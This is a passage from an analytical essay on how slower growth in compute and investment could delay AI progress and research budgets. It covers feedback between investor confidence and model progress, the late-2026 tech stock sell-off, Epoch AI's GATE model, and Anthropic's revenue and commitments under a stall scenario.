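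They also tried a version that assumes algorithmic progress depends partly on researchers and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, if compute growth fell to a quarter, the horizon would double roughly every 400 days. Continued hiring would help, but much less than continued growth in compute.

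The researchers tested part of the theory by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family share a training recipe. The theory requires the logarithm of the horizon to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after the researchers adjusted for how efficiently each model's compute was split between its size and its training data. This support is limited because there were only two families, the researchers estimated Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks, and the line bent slightly downwards at the top.

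The researchers applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longest for long tasks and high reliability because more of the remaining progress would come after the slowdown begins. They would be longer still if the bend is real. A version of the model with the bend delayed even week-long tasks by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

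Progress since then has been much faster than these dates assumed. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, about two doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. If the doubling time is 131 days, models would reach a month in August 2027. At 220 days they would reach it in early 2028, and at 524 days in late 2029. A severe compute slowdown would delay this milestone by a little over two years, but it would delay projects that take a person a year or a decade by far more.

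The acceleration at Anthropic is also evidence against strict proportionality. AI's own research work probably explains part of the acceleration, but Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes this explanation because it assumes that labour is never the bottleneck.

Tadepalli examines the opposite extreme, in which AI does research while the number of people and the amount of compute stay fixed. Progress can keep accelerating only if models learn to do new kinds of research tasks fast enough and run more efficiently on the tasks they can already do. In the central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and sustained acceleration requires a factor of 2. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The model also leaves out the compute used for training and experiments, so it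 can't show that research would survive a shortage of compute for either.

### How a slowdown could feed on itself

The first illustration takes the fall in compute growth as given. In practice, investors would respond to the slower progress, which could lower compute growth again. To describe this feedback, let e be the percentage by which investment growth falls when progress slows by 1%, and p the percentage by which progress slows when investment growth falls by 1%.

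Suppose e = 0.8, p = 0.54, and some setback slows progress by 10%.

1. Investment growth falls by 0.8 × 10% = 8%.
2. That slows progress by another 0.54 × 8% = 4.3%.
3. Investment growth falls by a further 3.5%, which slows progress by another 1.9%.

Each round is 0.432 times the size of the one before, so the total is

10% × (1 + ep + (ep)² + …) = 10% / (1 − ep) ≈ 17.6%

The loop multiplies the original slowdown by about 1.8. The value of p is compute's share from the first illustration, so it assumes that investment has no effect on algorithms. The value of e is only a guess. Other values change the result a great deal:

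| e | p | Multiplier | A 10% slowdown becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 (algorithms need compute, staff keeps growing) | 3.6 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 1 (algorithms slow in proportion) | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | None | The loop doesn't settle |

When ep reaches 1, every round is as large as the last, and something outside the loop, such as revenue from existing products or a new method, has to stop the decline. The formula is only a rough guide for large slowdowns, because investors who tolerate one weak model may panic after three.

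Nobody has measured e for AI, and it probably differs between one company and the whole field, because customers compare a model with its rivals. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 45% in the third, while its models were improving faster than before. Mowshowitz attributes the weaker quarter partly to strong competition from GPT-6 Astra and partly to customers' complaints about several Claude models. A company can lose revenue by falling behind while the field speeds up, but customers would have less reason to switch if every company slowed equally.

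Epoch AI built a fuller version of the loop into *GATE* (2025), a computer model of AI and the world economy. The first part turns investment in chips and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into the share of job tasks that AI can do. The third calculates the resulting economic output, some of which becomes new investment in AI.

In the two-number formula, investors react to recent progress. *GATE* instead models a planner who chooses investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time and who, in the basic version, knows the future. This planner would keep investing through a lull, knowing it would end, and would cut back before a plateau became visible. Rapid expansion is also more expensive in the model, as it is when everyone wants chips at once, so the planner spreads construction over time.

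Real investors have neither perfect foresight nor a common plan. An optional part of *GATE* makes the model more realistic by letting investors be unsure how much compute they need to automate a given amount of work, and revise their beliefs as results arrive. Epoch AI expects such uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. A disappointing AI model would then reduce investment both by earning less and by leading investors to think the remaining work needs more compute than they had thought.

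Another optional part of *GATE* allows for benefits that companies can't capture, such as when a published method helps competitors. Companies invest too little in this kind of research even in good times. *GATE* has no lenders, bankruptcies or rival laboratories, so it is better suited to studying how fast investment should grow than to predicting how suddenly it could stop.

### The autumn of 2026

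Investors can lose confidence without a slowdown in progress. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, three companies that rent out computing for AI, fell more than 30% in October 2026, as investors compared spending on data centres with the revenue from it. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315. That was about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026).

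Chip stocks did worse. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026) reports that a chip-stock index lost a quarter of its value in October and November. By 4 December the Nasdaq had fallen a little further, to 24,187.

Two weeks after tech stocks had their worst day in a year, METR published its estimate that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, faster than any earlier one. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) lists investors' worries as financing, returns on AI spending, and the chance that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction, rather than the pace of AI progress. Almazora adds that the highest bond yields in a decade had made debt more expensive, which also made investors wary of companies that borrow to build.

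Doubts about returns had been growing since at least the summer. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies' alarm at their AI bills. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman of OpenAI called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. These customers were judging whether current models were worth their price, which they couldn't determine from better benchmark scores alone.

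The same multiplier applies when the first shock is to capital. With e = 0.8 and p = 0.54, a 10% fall in investment growth slows progress by 5.4%, which leads investors to cut back further, and investment growth eventually falls by 17.6%. But share prices are only one influence on investment, and it is too early to see any effect on research. The latest figures for Anthropic's compute spending end in September, before share prices began to fall.

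Slowing progress may have little direct effect on investment by the largest developers. Press reports before the filing put Anthropic's target valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Raising $50 billion would mean selling 2.5% of the company at the higher valuation and 3.3% at the lower one. The lower valuation makes raising the money more expensive, but it is hardly a reason to stop. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, also concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

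Companies that borrow to build data centres are more exposed to a slowdown. Their lenders care about the value of the chips and the reliability of the tenants, and a fall in either can stop a project. Large developers rent much of their compute, so trouble at the companies building data centres could affect research later, when the next data centre isn't ready on time.

### Four causes of a slowdown

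The effect on research also depends on why progress slowed. The table gives the most likely effects of each of four causes acting alone. These effects are inferences, since nobody has observed most of these situations in modern AI.

| Cause | Start-ups | Large companies | Universities | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker returns from current methods | Investors favour those with a different method | Smaller increases in training, more money for products | Gain ground, because scale matters less | New designs, efficient learning |
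| Scarce capital | New companies lose funding first | Those with cash and revenue continue | Can hire researchers and rent compute more cheaply | Safer projects with early results |
| Limits on chips or power | Larger companies outbid them | Long contracts protect their supply | Pay more for less compute | Efficient algorithms, smaller models |
| Agreed limits on development | Gain if the limits apply only to the largest models | Money moves from frontier training to products and safety | Gain work testing and checking models | Safety, evaluation, verification |

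Weaker returns would hurt some kinds of research and help others. After pre-training gave disappointing results in 2024, companies moved resources into reasoning and kept raising their total spending. When a method's returns weaken, a company that still has money is likely to search harder for a replacement. Scarce capital would threaten that search, because investors tend to drop the riskiest experiments first.

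The price of compute would help show what caused a slowdown. If returns or funding weakened, companies would want less compute and its price should fall. If electricity or chips ran short, the price should rise while companies were still trying to expand. A researcher with a fixed grant could buy more compute in the first case and less in the second, even if published benchmark results were the same.

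Agreed limits are the only one of the four causes that developers would choose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of frontier development. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures on research and compute to change under such coordination.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) puts safety work's share of research compute at about 6% for the week of 13 to 20 July. Research led by AI itself took about 12%. If an agreement halved total research compute but left the amount used for safety work unchanged, safety's share would double to about 12%. A rise in the share would therefore be weak evidence of more safety research, and the number of chips devoted to it would be a better measure.

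Agreed limits would also remove a reason to keep spending. Mowshowitz describes automated AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company in that position can't easily cut research unless its rivals do too, even when returns are poor. If every large developer accepted the same limit, each could spend less on training without falling behind. Investors might welcome that, or conclude that the promised revenue would never come.

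### What would protect research budgets

Revenue is the main protection that earlier AI research lacked. A trained model can keep earning money when its successor disappoints, and businesses can take years to find uses for it. Slower progress would even help in one respect, by keeping each model competitive for longer. If a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month above its running costs, it makes a profit of $200 million after six months in use and $1.4 billion after a year.

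Competitors would soon reduce that gain. A company whose best model has stopped improving is easier to catch, and customers choosing among several equally good models would push prices down. The extra months would most help a company with loyal customers or an unusually cheap way to run its models.

Cheaper compute could also protect research. If a laboratory's budget fell by 30% and the price of compute by 40%, it could buy about 17% more compute than before. Start-ups and universities that rent it by the hour would benefit most. Anthropic and other companies with long contracts would still owe the old prices, but they might have spare capacity they had already paid for. Experiments using that capacity would cost little extra, so research could continue for some time after investors lost interest.

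The low prices might not last, since builders would cancel new data centres and existing chips would age. Researchers could have plenty of compute for two or three years, then too little just when a new method needed more.

Research is also the easiest large expense to cut. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a quarter on compute, a third of it to serve customers and the rest on research, and has to save $2 billion. Customers still expect their service, so the whole $2 billion comes out of the $6.7 billion for research. A 20% cut in the total therefore becomes a 30% cut in research. If customers' use were growing at the same time, the research cut would be deeper.

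How long the protection could last depends on how deep the slowdown is. In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included a stall among its four scenarios for the rest of the decade, alongside slower, continued and faster progress. As a harsh test of the stall, suppose models stopped improving now and Anthropic's quarterly revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $17 billion. The company would collect about $289 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. With the $131 billion it has in hand, it would have $420 billion to meet $448 billion in commitments, and it would still have to pay its staff.

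Anthropic could therefore meet its obligations for several years of a complete stall, but it would need new money, better terms or more customers to keep doing so until 2031. The test leaves out the revenue growth that would probably continue for a time as more businesses adopted existing models. It also leaves out price cuts and customer losses, which would reduce revenue. If revenue were 20% lower throughout, the gap would grow from $28 billion to about $86 billion.

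In *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), Erich Grunewald put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global investment in AI. The 26.7% fall in private investment in 2022 was about half that size. He thought the most likely causes of a winter were an end to the gains from scaling, models' failure to cope with situations unlike their training data, and a shortage of good data. All three are forms of weaker returns, whereas the fall in share prices in 2026 began with financial doubts while models were improving quickly.

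Grunewald expected products such as ChatGPT to become profitable within a year or two. He also argued that investors were mostly betting on ordinary products, so a long wait for AI that transforms the economy need not end the boom. His profit forecast was somewhat early for Anthropic, whose operations first brought in cash in 2026, but the demand he predicted did arrive. His argument about investors is weaker now than in 2023. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, about 1.5 times its current yearly revenue, so its suppliers and investors are already relying on products that earn far more than today's.
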